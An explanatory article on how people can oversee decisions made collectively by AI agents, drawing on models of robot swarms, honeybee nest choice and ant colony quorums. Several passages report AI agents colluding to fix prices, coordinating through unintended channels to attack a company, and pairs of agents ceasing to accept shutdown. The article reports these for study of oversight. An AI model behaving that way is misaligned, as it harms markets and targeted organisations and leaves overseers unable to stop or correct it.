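# Human Oversight of Decisions Made Collectively by Many AI Agents

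## Decisions made by groups of agents, and where a person can step in

A group of insects, robots or AI programs can reach a decision that no single member made. The members influence one another until most of them support the same option, and the group then acts on it. Human oversight of such a decision means that a person can follow how support builds up and change the outcome while there is still time. A person can oversee a single decision-maker by inspecting and correcting it, but even successfully inspecting and correcting one agent in a group may leave the group's decision unchanged.

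Suppose ten agents have to choose between options A and B. Each agent sees what the other nine support, and they take turns, in random order, adopting whichever option most of those nine support. Seven start out supporting A and three support B. A person watching them knows that B is better and switches one A-supporter to B, which leaves six for A and four for B. Each remaining A-supporter now sees five others for A and four for B, so it does not switch. Each B-supporter, including the one just corrected, sees six for A and three for B, so it switches to A. Soon all ten support A, as they would have if the person had not stepped in.

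Switching two agents would have produced a tie, which the next agent to act would have broken. Switching three would have put B ahead by six to four, and the same copying that undid the smaller correction would then have spread B to all ten agents. Asking one agent for its reasons helps no more than correcting one agent, because every A-supporter can truthfully answer that most of the others support A, which doesn't tell the person whether A is any good.

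Correction has more effect under some other copying rules. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?* (Valentini, 2019), a review of the field, describes both the majority rule used above and the voter model, in which an agent adopts the opinion of one neighbour picked at random. With six agents for A and four for B, the chance that the next turn converts a B-supporter is 4/10 × 6/9, and the chance that it converts an A-supporter is 6/10 × 4/9. These chances are equal, as they are at every other split, so the expected number of A-supporters never changes. The process ends only when that number reaches ten or zero, so A's chance of winning equals its share of supporters. Correcting one of the original seven therefore cuts A's chance from 70% to 60%.

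Researchers have built machines that decide in much the same way. Robohub's *Robust distributed decision making in robot swarms* describes an experiment with kilobots, small, cheap robots that move at random around an arena of 1.2 square metres. At any moment, each robot is either updating its belief or signalling that A or B is the best choice.

### The terms

An agent here is any unit that senses, communicates and acts, whether an insect, a robot or a program built on a language model. This is looser than the definition Wooldridge and Jennings gave thirty years ago, in which an intelligent agent has autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability (cited in Ko and Jin, 2026, *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*). The looser definition lets us use the same terms for bees and software.

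A collective decision is a choice that results from the members' interactions and, by Valentini's test, cannot be traced back to any individual agent once it is made. Agents reach distributed consensus when they agree by exchanging information, without a central decider. Valentini reserves "consensus" for unanimity but accepts a large majority as a collective decision. If a swarm sets off for one site while a few members still favour another, those few may get lost. But designers sometimes leave a minority in disagreement on purpose, so that the group keeps exploring when conditions change. The ten agents above have no such minority once A has won, and their copying rule can never bring them back to B.

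Much of the research concerns the best-of-n problem, which is choosing the best of n options when each agent has only noisy, partial information. *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* formally defined it in 2017. Each option has a quality and a cost. In Valentini's example of honeybees looking for a home, a site's quality depends on its volume, exposure to the sun and height above the ground, and its cost is its distance. The best option is clear when the highest-quality one also has the lowest cost, but when higher quality comes with higher cost, no option is uniquely best and the group's designer has to decide how to weigh the two. An overseer also needs a view on that trade-off to judge whether the group chose wrongly.

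Groups are good at this problem because repeated exchange lets them combine many unreliable readings into one reliable choice, as *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) explains for robots. In these exchanges, one agent recruits another to support an option, and the recruit may then recruit others. A group that has to act also needs a quorum, the level of support at which it stops deliberating and commits. With a quorum of eight, the ten agents would have committed to A as soon as the first B-supporter switched. The person's correction would have delayed that commitment by one switch.

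### Votes, orchestrators and groups without a leader

When agents vote without interacting, a person can audit each ballot separately, and correcting one changes only that vote because no other agent responds to it. Independent errors also tend to cancel out. For example, if nine agents are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time.

A large majority among agents built on the same language model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents are not independent even when they don't communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on a group of 30 agents that came online together to build a computer game. Eighteen of them each created a separate line of work in the shared code and named it "mvp-game-loop". If so many agents chose the same arbitrary name, they may well make the same mistake.

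When agents talk before they vote, the result is a collective decision even though they cast ballots. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss a choice, such as whom to hire, and then vote. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, and each of the decisive facts was known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Over 400 trials per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models in only 17 to 36%. The agents could judge the evidence, but they failed to share it or to give it weight against an apparent consensus, and a perfect count of the votes would not have revealed that failure.

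Many groups of AI agents are partly centralised under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others. Anthropic's developer guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement in most cases. The orchestrator gives an overseer an obvious place to watch and intervene, but the view from there is incomplete. What one agent discovers reaches another only through the orchestrator, and Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. A person who reads only the orchestrator's summaries will miss those details too.

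The same guide describes groups with no coordinator, whose members read from and write to a shared store of findings. Anthropic counts it as an advantage that the other agents carry on if any one stops, but this also makes the group harder for an overseer to halt. Two agents in such a group can also keep answering each other's notes endlessly unless the designers add a stopping rule. The rule may be a time limit, a number of rounds without new findings, or an agent assigned to decide when the answer is sufficient. Working systems often combine the two arrangements, with an orchestrator for the overall task and a shared store for part of it, so a person may need to find out which parts of a decision went through the orchestrator.

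### Five points of intervention

A group's operator is the person who watches and influences it while it works. The role predates language models. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, by Kolling, Walker and colleagues, surveyed the research on people and robot swarms. An operator, or the designer beforehand, can change the outcome at five points in the process: the agents' information, their influence on each other, the group's membership, the quorum and the execution of the decision.

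Information means what the agents can find out. The ten agents in the example never examine A or B and only hear one another. An operator who let all of them inspect the options would address the cause of the error instead of correcting one agent that passes it on. Results from Anthropic's groups of four suggest how large the effect can be, since the same models often failed but chose almost perfectly when one agent had every fact. The operator must have the right information or know where the agents can find it, and giving false information to every agent does more harm than giving it to one.

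An agent's influence on a group decision depends on which agents hear it, how often, and how much weight they give it. Valentini's robots advertise an option for a time proportional to its quality, so better options reach more listeners. If the four B-supporters in the example signalled for twice as long as the six A-supporters, eight signals for B would go out for every six for A. Operators can also close a channel, but agents may find another. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game and gave each the aim of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still colluded by using the public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

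A person can also change the group's membership. Removing one A-supporter from the original ten leaves six against three, and A still wins, so removing a single agent can be as futile as correcting it. Changing the mix of models may achieve more, because agents built on several different models are less likely to share a blind spot than ten copies of one.

A higher quorum keeps the decision open for longer. Raising it from eight to ten would give the operator in the example a few more turns to act, but the group would decide more slowly. The change alone would not help B, because the copying would continue to favour A in the extra time.

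A person can step in at execution, when the group's choice is turned into action, by withholding approval, limiting how fast the agents act, or shutting them down. The person doesn't need to understand how the group reached its choice, which makes this approach attractive when the group is large. But it doesn't change the group. All ten agents still support A, and they will choose it again if the operator tells them to repeat the decision under the same rule.

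Stopping a group also depends on its members accepting the stop. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It does not know how much its action is worth to the person, and waiting helps it avoid harm because the person will probably block a harmful action. If the agent's belief about that worth follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how erratically the person decides, then waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). With σ² = 4 and β = 1, the threshold is 2, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 1 waits, and an agent that expects 3 acts without asking.

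Two agents that would each wait for a person's decision when alone also wait together if the value of both acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone. Agrawal and colleagues show that in several cases where the joint value is not that sum, agents that are corrigible alone are no longer corrigible as a pair. The analysis covers two agents that reason strategically about each other, not a swarm of thousands. Still, one counterexample shows that testing agents separately cannot guarantee that the group will stop.

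### Before, during and after

A person can set rules beforehand, influence a decision in progress, or veto it at the end. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run that involved all three to some degree. The company set groups of agents to work on the open question of whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations of fluid motion. Before the run, staff divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another. They gave the versions of the problem that called for a proof and those that called for a disproof to separate groups, so that agents pursuing one answer could not crowd out the other by recruiting the agents working on it.

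Staff intervened repeatedly during the run. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, staff moved agents over from other tasks and gave them the new result, which changed both which agents were working on the problem and what information they had. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the solution had received such guidance. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A failed check would have served as a veto that did not depend on trusting the agents, though few decisions outside mathematics allow such a clear final check.

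Rules set in advance need none of the operator's attention during the run, but they can't be adapted to anything the designer failed to foresee. An operator who influences the group while it is still deciding can respond to the unexpected if they can tell which choice the group is heading towards. With a veto, the operator has to judge only the final choice, but the group has already spent its time and effort by then, and the veto is useless if the group acts the instant it commits.

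### Why the question is pressing in 2026

The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents working at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages in roughly 88 hours, an average of eight or nine every second. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the whole effort cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, so few organisations can afford such a run for now. Smaller groups cost less and are already useful. Anthropic set 45 coordinating agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and they found 266. Agents working separately in assigned parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. In the parts that both methods searched, they cost about the same per flaw, but only 12 of the flaws they found were the same, which gives a company a reason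 to run both.

Oversight has not grown at the same rate. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) doubts that people can keep track of more than about ten agents and favors outlawing large swarms. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face after coordinating through channels that nobody had intended for that purpose. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from this attack that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe in groups.

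Anderson works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that has made this problem a funding priority. The foundation's reason, given in *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, is that collusion and cascading failure are "fundamentally population-level phenomena", and that oversight designed for individual agents may not scale to large populations of them. In the pricing game, for example, each agent had an ordinary instruction to make money, and the price-fixing existed only in their interaction. Cascading failures can also start with agents pursuing ordinary goals. When Anthropic had agents share a computer system of limited capacity, each began checking the queue up to 30 times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

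Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, accept that safer individual agents make a safer group more likely, but argue that the conditions under which agents interact need as much investment. On 11 June 2026 the foundation announced funding for such research in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation and ARIA is a British government research funder. Google's charitable arm also supports the call. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the full text of the call, offers up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for more ambitious ones. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) explains the company's support by pointing out that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation, and that nobody yet has the tools to predict or monitor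 sudden changes in how a large group of agents behaves.

The call is mainly about agents with many different owners. Having a single owner removes some of the difficulty, since one organisation can configure every agent, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that errors can still cascade and coordination can still fail. Much of what the foundation wants to fund would be useful in either case. It asks for displays that let a person explore and question a population of agents while it runs, and for ways to trace a failure to particular agents or exchanges. It also asks for research on which agents should receive which information, and for circuit breakers and limits on how often agents may act. The Cooperative AI Foundation's later *New Memo* adds continuous monitoring and automated containment, which would give part of the operator's job to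 a machine.

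## How honeybee swarms choose a nest site

A honeybee swarm has no leader, yet it usually picks the best nest site its members find. In late spring or early summer, a crowded colony splits. The old queen leaves with half or more of the workers, up to 10,000 bees, and they cluster on a nearby branch while they look for a cavity to live in. Choosing one often takes several days (Seeley, 1977). Most of the bees never visit any candidate site, and most of those that do visit only one, according to the review *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. Almost no bee can compare sites itself, so the comparison has to come from how the bees influence one another.

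### From search to take-off

Seeley, Visscher and Passino describe the whole process in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (American Scientist, 2006). Several hundred scouts search independently. A scout that finds an acceptable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while shaking her abdomen, circles back and repeats the circuit. The angle of the run indicates the site's direction, and the length of the run indicates its distance. She performs more circuits for a better site, often 100 or more after her first visit to an excellent one but only about a dozen after a visit to a mediocre one.

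The scout then revisits the site, returns and dances again, each time with about 15 fewer circuits, until she stops. This decline increases the difference in advertising between good and mediocre sites. A scout that starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, while one that starts with 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45. A site whose first dance is three times as long therefore gets seven times as many circuits in total.

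Other scouts follow the dances and fly to the sites. Each recruit inspects the site herself and dances for it only if she also finds it good enough. Some recruits become dancers and bring in more recruits, so support for the best site grows fastest. The number of uncommitted scouts is limited, and as the best site attracts most of them, the other sites lose supporters faster than they gain them.

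The decline in dancing also helps the swarm agree. When Seeley, Visscher and Passino simulated scouts that shortened their dances by more on each visit, the swarm struggled to gather enough support for any site. When scouts shortened them by less, several sites quickly reached a quorum at the same time and the decision split. The best balance came when scouts shortened their dances by 15 to 20 circuits per visit, close to what real bees do.

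The swarm commits to a site when 10 to 20 scouts are there at the same time, which means about 150 are visiting it overall. Researchers do not know how the scouts sense this quorum. Scouts from that site then return to the cluster and start piping, which involves pressing against other bees and vibrating. This prompts those bees to warm their flight muscles to 33–35°C. The warm-up usually takes an hour or more, and then the swarm takes off.

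The dances are the easiest part of this process to watch, but they don't show when the swarm has decided. Seeley and colleagues tested this on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has almost no trees and therefore few natural nest sites. They offered swarms two identical, excellent nest boxes in different directions. The swarms consistently began preparing for flight once 15 or more bees were at one box, and they routinely took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both boxes.

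In another experiment, the researchers put five good boxes side by side, so that scouts visiting the location spread out among them and took longer to reach a quorum at any one. Four swarms took an average of 442 minutes from discovery to take-off, compared with 196 minutes when the location had a single box. The researchers delayed the decision without handling the bees or making the site worse.

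Agreement among the dancers still matters for the flight. A swarm occasionally takes off while its scouts are advertising several sites, but every time the researchers saw this happen, the swarm could not fly away. It has to settle again, and the scouts keep dancing until one site predominates.

### How well swarms choose

In *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, Seeley and Buhrman (1999) labelled every bee in three swarms and filmed every dance to see how agreement forms. Only 2 to 4% of the bees danced. These dancers reported 13 sites in one swarm, 5 in another and 11 in the third. No site had a clear lead during the first half of the decision, but in the last hour or so every dancer in a swarm advertised the same site. No swarm chose the first site its scouts reported, and the swarm with 13 sites chose the ninth one reported, so early counts would have predicted the result poorly.

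Most scouts that had danced for a losing site stopped dancing altogether, and only some switched to the winner. Growing agreement among the dancers therefore comes mainly from dissenters dropping out, which makes it weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks. In one swarm, scouts began advertising a new site on the final morning, when eight bees were already dancing for the eventual winner, and the new site seems to have been advertised too late to catch up. It is unknown whether the new site was better, because these swarms chose among natural cavities that nobody had rated.

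Seeley and Buhrman (2001) solved that problem by building the options themselves. They gave swarms on Appledore Island five nest boxes with identical entrances of 15 square centimetres. One box held 40 litres, a volume bees prefer, and the others held 15 litres, which bees accept if they find nothing better. The large box was in a different one of the five locations in each of five trials, and the people counting scouts did not know which box it was. The swarms chose the large box in four of the five trials.

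In the first trial, a scout appeared at one of the small boxes at 8:43 in the morning, and nobody saw one at the large box until 12:26. The large box still drew far more scouts during the afternoon, and the swarm took off towards it at 16:50. The small boxes' head start of nearly four hours did not decide the outcome, partly because they had attracted only a few bees in that time. Five trials are too few to estimate reliably how often swarms err, but they show that a swarm can recover from finding the worse options first.

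In experiments to work out what counts as a mediocre box, Seeley and Buhrman also changed a swarm's decision while it was being made. They offered the swarm a 40-litre box and a 15-litre box. By early afternoon nine bees were visible at the large box and only one or two at the small one. At 12:30 the researchers enlarged the large box's entrance from 15 to 60 square centimetres, which makes a cavity unattractive to bees. The number of scouts there fell sharply, the number at the small box climbed, and at 13:28 the swarm took off towards the small box. Two other swarms reversed their preference in the same way. The researchers changed what every scout found when she next inspected the large box, and the bees' own process then changed the decision without anyone correcting individual scouts.

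### Stop signals

Scouts also act directly against rival sites. A scout can butt a dancing bee with her head while giving a brief vibration, known as the stop signal. One signal rarely has an immediate effect, but repeated signals make the dancer more likely to stop dancing. This is cross-inhibition, in which supporters of one option cause supporters of another to drop it.

Seeley and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, first filmed 40 dancers in two swarms. Twenty-three of them received a total of 109 stop signals and stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. The researchers then gave two other swarms a choice between two identical boxes, to find out which scouts were stopping which dancers. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow, and used a microphone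 to detect each signal a dancer received.

While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. The imbalance was much larger than the numbers of marked scouts could explain. It disappeared once piping began, when dancers received 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from their own. By then the signals were suppressing all dancing, which helps ensure that the scouts are on the cluster when the swarm leaves.

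The researchers also watched two swarms that had only one box. In those swarms, 26% of 38 dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66% of 74 dancers when there were two boxes. Together these results are strong evidence that scouts aim the signal at rivals. They don't show directly that the signal improves the choice, because the boxes were identical and the researchers did not block or add signals. The evidence for an improvement comes from a mathematical model.

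### Why a swarm waits when both sites are poor

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed equations based on the stop-signal observations. Let yA and yB be the shares of scouts committed to sites A and B, and let yU be the share committed to neither. Without random noise, the model is:

dyA/dt = gA·yU − aA·yA + rA·yA·yU − s·yA·yB

dyB/dt = gB·yU − aB·yB + rB·yB·yU − s·yA·yB

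yU = 1 − yA − yB

The left-hand side of the first equation is how fast A's share of the scouts changes. That share rises when uncommitted scouts discover A on their own, at rate gA, and falls when A's supporters abandon it spontaneously, at rate aA. The third term is recruitment, at rate rA. It contains both yA and yU because A's supporters have to meet uncommitted scouts to recruit them. The last term is cross-inhibition, where s is the strength of the stop signal. It depends on meetings between supporters of the two sites, and a scout that is stopped becomes uncommitted instead of switching to the other site.

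Now suppose that both sites have the same value v. Pais and colleagues set the discovery and recruitment rates to v and the abandonment rate to 1/v, so that scouts take up good sites more readily and leave them more slowly. Call A's lead D = yA − yB. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the discovery and stop-signal terms, which are the same for both sites, and leaves:

dD/dt = D·(v·yU − 1/v)

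The lead grows if v·yU is greater than 1/v, that is, if yU exceeds 1/v². If yU is smaller, any lead shrinks and the swarm returns to an even split. Stop signals take equal numbers of scouts from both camps, so they favour neither site directly. They break a deadlock by enlarging the pool of uncommitted scouts, from which the larger camp recruits more.

The critical strength s* is the one that leaves exactly 1/v² of the scouts uncommitted when the swarm is evenly split. Each site then has a share y = (1 − 1/v²)/2 = (v² − 1)/(2v²). In a steady state dyA/dt is zero, so:

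1/v − y/v + y/v − s*·y² = 0

The middle terms cancel, which gives s* = 1/(v·y²). Substituting for y gives:

s* = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

The formula applies when v is greater than 1. When v is 1 or less, the condition would require at least 100% of the scouts to be uncommitted, so no amount of stop signalling can break the deadlock. The critical strength is 32/9, or about 3.56, for v = 2 and 500/576, or about 0.87, for v = 5.

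A swarm whose stop-signal strength is 2 waits when two equal sites are poor and picks one at random when both are good, without changing its rules. With two sites of value 2, it settles with about 41% of scouts behind each and 19% uncommitted, short of the 25% needed for a lead to grow. With two sites of value 5, a lead can grow with only 4% uncommitted, and about 7% are uncommitted at an even split. A small chance lead therefore grows until one site has about 84% of the scouts and the other 12%.

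Waiting makes sense for the bees because uncommitted scouts can keep looking. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, two equally poor sites stayed deadlocked until scouts found a better third site, which the swarm then chose. But the swarm can't wait forever for a better site, because it is living on the honey its members carried from the old hive. Pais and colleagues show in simulation that gradually strengthening the stop signal would break the deadlock, because once the signal's strength passes s*, the swarm settles for one of the poor sites. The simulation doesn't establish whether real bees do this.

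An operator who sees a group stuck between two options should therefore check whether either is any good before pushing for a decision. The quorum also limits which sites can be chosen. In the model, once one site has pulled ahead and the shares have settled, 1/v² of the scouts always remain uncommitted. With two sites of value 2, support for the winner can never exceed 75%, however strong the stop signals are. A quorum of 80% would rule out such sites, while the sites of value 5 in the example above would pass.

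Pais and colleagues also found that when one site is better than the other, the swarm can settle on the worse one if the strength of cross-inhibition, s, is too high, because an early lead for either site can sustain itself. The smallest difference in value that the swarm can reliably detect also grows with s. An operator who strengthens cross-inhibition to end a deadlock may therefore get a quick decision for the wrong option.

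The formula for s* applies only to two options. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, showed that with the same settings a swarm can't break a deadlock among three or more equally good sites. In their version, a swarm can break the deadlock if scouts signal to one another enough relative to how often they discover or abandon sites on their own. The amount of signalling that guarantees a decision rises roughly with the square of the number of sites, so a shorter list of options would make it easier for such a group to decide.

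Engineers have adapted these rules for artificial agents, including robots. *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017) presents a design in which agents slowly give more weight to one another's opinions until the group's average opinion is strong enough, and proves that such a group reaches a unanimous decision. This is useful if any decision is better than none, but it also means the group won't wait indefinitely for a better option.

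### When copying amplifies errors

All of this depends on scouts inspecting sites for themselves. List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2008), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, simulated what happens when they don't. Their model has 200 scouts and five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10, so the best two are hard to tell apart. The chance that a scout who isn't dancing will take up site j in the next period is:

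p = (1 − λ)·π + λ·f

Here π is the chance of finding the site unaided, 5% for each site, and f is the proportion of bees already dancing for it. The weight λ is how much the scouts rely on one another's dances when deciding where to look. At λ = 0 they ignore the dances, and at λ = 1 they go only to sites that other bees are dancing for.

A scout who has inspected a site dances for a time that reflects its quality, with a random error whose size depends on σ. At σ = 0.2, scouts typically judge the best site to be worth between 8.2 and 12.2. At σ = 1 the range is 3.7 to 27.2, so a single scout's opinion is nearly useless for separating the top sites. List and colleagues ran each combination 250 times. Under their stricter test, a site won if it had more than twice the support of the runner-up and more than 20% of all scouts were dancing. The best site won this often:

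| Reliance on others' dances (λ) | Accurate scouts (σ = 0.2) | Inaccurate scouts (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 246 of 250 | 199 of 250 |
| 0.5 | 104 of 250 | 94 of 250 |
| 0.2 | 11 of 250 | 7 of 250 |

Communication mattered much more than individual accuracy. Inaccurate scouts that relied heavily on one another's dances did far better than accurate scouts that mostly searched alone. In nearly all the failures, no site won, and a wrong site won in only seven of the 1,500 runs. But forcing a decision when no site had won would have been risky. When List and colleagues declared the site with the most support the winner, accurate scouts with λ = 0.2 chose the best site in 176 runs and the second best in 63.

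In these runs the scouts used the dances to decide where to look, but always judged the site for themselves. List and colleagues then added a probability μ that a scout dances for a site without having judged it, in which case the length of the dance is unrelated to the site's quality. In one run with μ = 1 and λ = 0.8, support quickly snowballed for the second-worst site. Any other site could have gained that support just as easily, because the bees were amplifying only early random differences. The ten agents in the opening example failed for a similar reason, since none of them examined A or B.

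The best site still won consistently with some copying, as long as independent assessment was not too rare, so a group can tolerate a few members that merely repeat what they hear. Relying entirely on others to decide where to look was also harmful, because at λ = 1 no scout could discover a site that nobody was already advertising, however carefully she inspected sites. An overseer therefore needs to know how many members of a growing majority examined the option themselves, and whether anyone is still looking for alternatives.

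### What an observer can measure and change

The number of scouts at each site is easy to count and closely tied to the decision. In the five-box experiment, one person could visit every box in a 30-minute round. Filming the dances revealed much more, including which scouts quit and which switched, but analysing each swarm's 12 to 16 hours of video took more than 250 hours, which is fine for research but far too slow for intervening. Piping is also useful because an observer who hears it can tell that the swarm has committed, usually with an hour or so left before take-off.

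A count of supporters doesn't show whether a majority inspected the site or copied others. The paint marks in the stop-signal experiment provided some of this information, because the researchers applied them at the boxes and so knew which scouts had been there. For software agents, the equivalent would be a record of which agents opened the evidence before backing an option.

The experimenters also controlled which options the swarm considered. In the two-box trials, they removed any bee that danced for a site other than their boxes. Removing one agent out of ten achieved nothing in the opening example, but a scout who has just discovered a site may be the only bee that knows about it, so removing her before she recruits others removes the option. Removing her after others have inspected the site and begun to dance for it would probably change little. Early removal is also dangerous because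 it can eliminate the best option before any other bee has seen it.

Later in the process, a small change in an option's quality may have no effect. In the model of Pais and colleagues, a swarm that has settled on one site stays with it even after the other becomes slightly better, and switches only when the difference passes a threshold. Seeley and Buhrman's enlarged entrance worked, but they made the change while the swarm was still deciding, and it was large enough to turn the favourite into a site the bees would barely visit.

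The researchers also stopped the swarms from carrying out their decisions by keeping the queen in a small cage at the starting point. The swarms took off towards their chosen boxes, but none moved in.

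## How ant colonies trade speed against accuracy

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* also choose a new home by quorum, and they can adjust how much support they require. Colonies in danger require less, so they decide sooner but make more mistakes, while colonies that can wait require more.

### From leading to carrying

Most of the experiments use the rock ant, *Temnothorax albipennis*, which older papers call *Leptothorax albipennis*. Its workers are about 3 millimetres long, and a typical nest holds about 300. *Decentralized decision making by an ant colony* (Pradhan, Patra and Chowdhury, 2021) divides these workers into 100 scouts that assess new sites, 70 active ants that the scouts recruit, and 130 passive ants that wait for others to carry them.

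A scout that finds a cavity inspects it before recruiting for it, and takes longer over a poor one, according to *An agent-based model of collective nest choice by the ant Temnothorax albipennis*. She then returns to the old nest and leads a single nestmate to the site in a tandem run, in which the follower stays in close contact with her. The follower may then start leading others. Ants begin recruiting sooner for a good site, so its population grows faster, even though many of the ants organising the move visit only one site.

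Pratt, Mallon and Sumpter (2002), in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration*, found that only a third of a colony's workers ever recruit during a move. These recruiters lead tandem runs to the new site while it is fairly empty. Once a quorum of nestmates is there, they start carrying the passive ants over, which brings ants in three times as fast as tandem runs. In a model by Pratt and colleagues, the quorum helps the colony choose the best site because recruiters start carrying only after enough other ants have also accepted the site.

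Researchers know how these ants sense a quorum, but not how bees do. *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis* (Pratt, 2005) showed that a scout judges by how often she bumps into nestmates at the site. This takes her about two minutes, according to *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*. The method is imperfect because ants meet less often in a large nest, so they wait for a bigger population before they start carrying nestmates there.

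Once a scout starts carrying nestmates to a site, she stops checking whether it still has a quorum. When experimenters then emptied the site, scouts kept carrying nestmates to it. An operator who wants to reverse such a decision has to act before the quorum is reached or stop the carrying itself, because removing the supporters who formed the quorum has no effect after carrying begins.

### A quorum that changes with urgency

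*Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making* (Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2003) compared how rock ant colonies chose among nests in harsh and benign conditions. In harsh conditions, the colonies used a lower quorum, chose faster and were worse at telling good nests from poor ones. They had found all the available nests before they began to move, so their mistakes came from misjudging nests they already knew about, and more deliberation might have prevented them.

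A colony will also leave an undamaged nest if it finds a sufficiently better one. Dornhaus and colleagues (2004) found that colonies in this situation waited for more scouts to agree than colonies whose nests had been destroyed. Waiting added no risk, because the rest of the colony stayed safe in the old nest.

*A tunable algorithm for collective decision-making* (Pratt and Sumpter, 2006) covers both situations in a related species, *Temnothorax curvispinosus*. The ants went through the same steps whether their old nest was intact or destroyed, and changed only how readily they searched for sites and accepted them. A designer of artificial agents could likewise keep one set of rules and give the operator a setting for urgency. This design would be easier to test than one with a separate emergency procedure.

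The quorum also depends on colony size. When researchers split colonies, the smaller groups used a lower quorum and took no longer to decide, according to *Colony size affects collective decision-making in the ant Temnothorax albipennis*. If a designer sets an AI group's quorum as a fixed number, an operator who removes many agents may therefore have to lower it, or the group may never reach it.

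Lowering the quorum lets a colony both decide sooner and move its passive majority sooner because, as *Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants* points out, the same threshold ends the deliberation and starts the fast carrying. Engineers can separate these two functions, for example by letting AI agents prepare to act quickly while still requiring strong agreement before they start.

### The drift-diffusion model

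*On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (Marshall et al., 2009) compares insect colonies with primate brains. In both, separate populations of neurons or insects build up evidence for rival options, and the first population to reach a threshold determines the decision. The paper analyses colonies using the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to describe how people choose between two options.

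The model follows a single number x, the balance of evidence. For a colony, x is roughly the better site's lead in supporters. It starts at zero and changes according to:

dx = A·dt + c·dW

The drift A is how fast the evidence moves towards the better site on average. The term dW is random noise, and c is its strength. The group chooses the better site if x reaches +z first and the worse site if x reaches −z first. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give formulas equivalent to these:

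Error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2Az/c²))

Mean decision time = (z/A)·tanh(Az/c²)

The second formula follows from the first. If the error rate is E, then x ends at +z with probability 1 − E and at −z with probability E, so its average final value is z(1 − 2E). Since x rises by A per unit of time on average, this average also equals A times the mean decision time. The mean decision time is therefore (z/A)(1 − 2E), and substituting the formula for E turns 1 − 2E into tanh(Az/c²).

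With A = 0.5 and c = 1, the formulas give:

| Threshold z | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 12% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 2% | 7.7 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 cuts errors from about 27% to 5% but makes the decision take almost six times as long. Each extra unit of threshold adds a little over two units of time, but the first prevents 15 errors in every 100 decisions and the last only three. The best threshold depends on how harmful delay is, and each minute of delay does more harm to a colony in a ruined nest than to one in an intact nest.

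### Buying accuracy without knowing the answer

An operator can raise a quorum without judging which option is right. In the opening example, the person knew that B was better and still failed to change the result. Setting a quorum requires knowing only how harmful a mistake would be and how long the group can wait. When the agents understand the problem better than the operator does, those are much easier to judge than which option is right.

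A higher quorum isn't always better. Suppose ten agents inspect a site independently, and each accepts a good site 80% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. With a quorum of six, the group accepts 97% of good sites and only 5% of bad ones. A single decision-maker who becomes more willing to accept good options also accepts more bad ones, but a group with a quorum can accept more good options and fewer bad ones (reviewed in Bose, 2017). With a quorum of nine, however, the same ten agents would accept only 38% of good sites.

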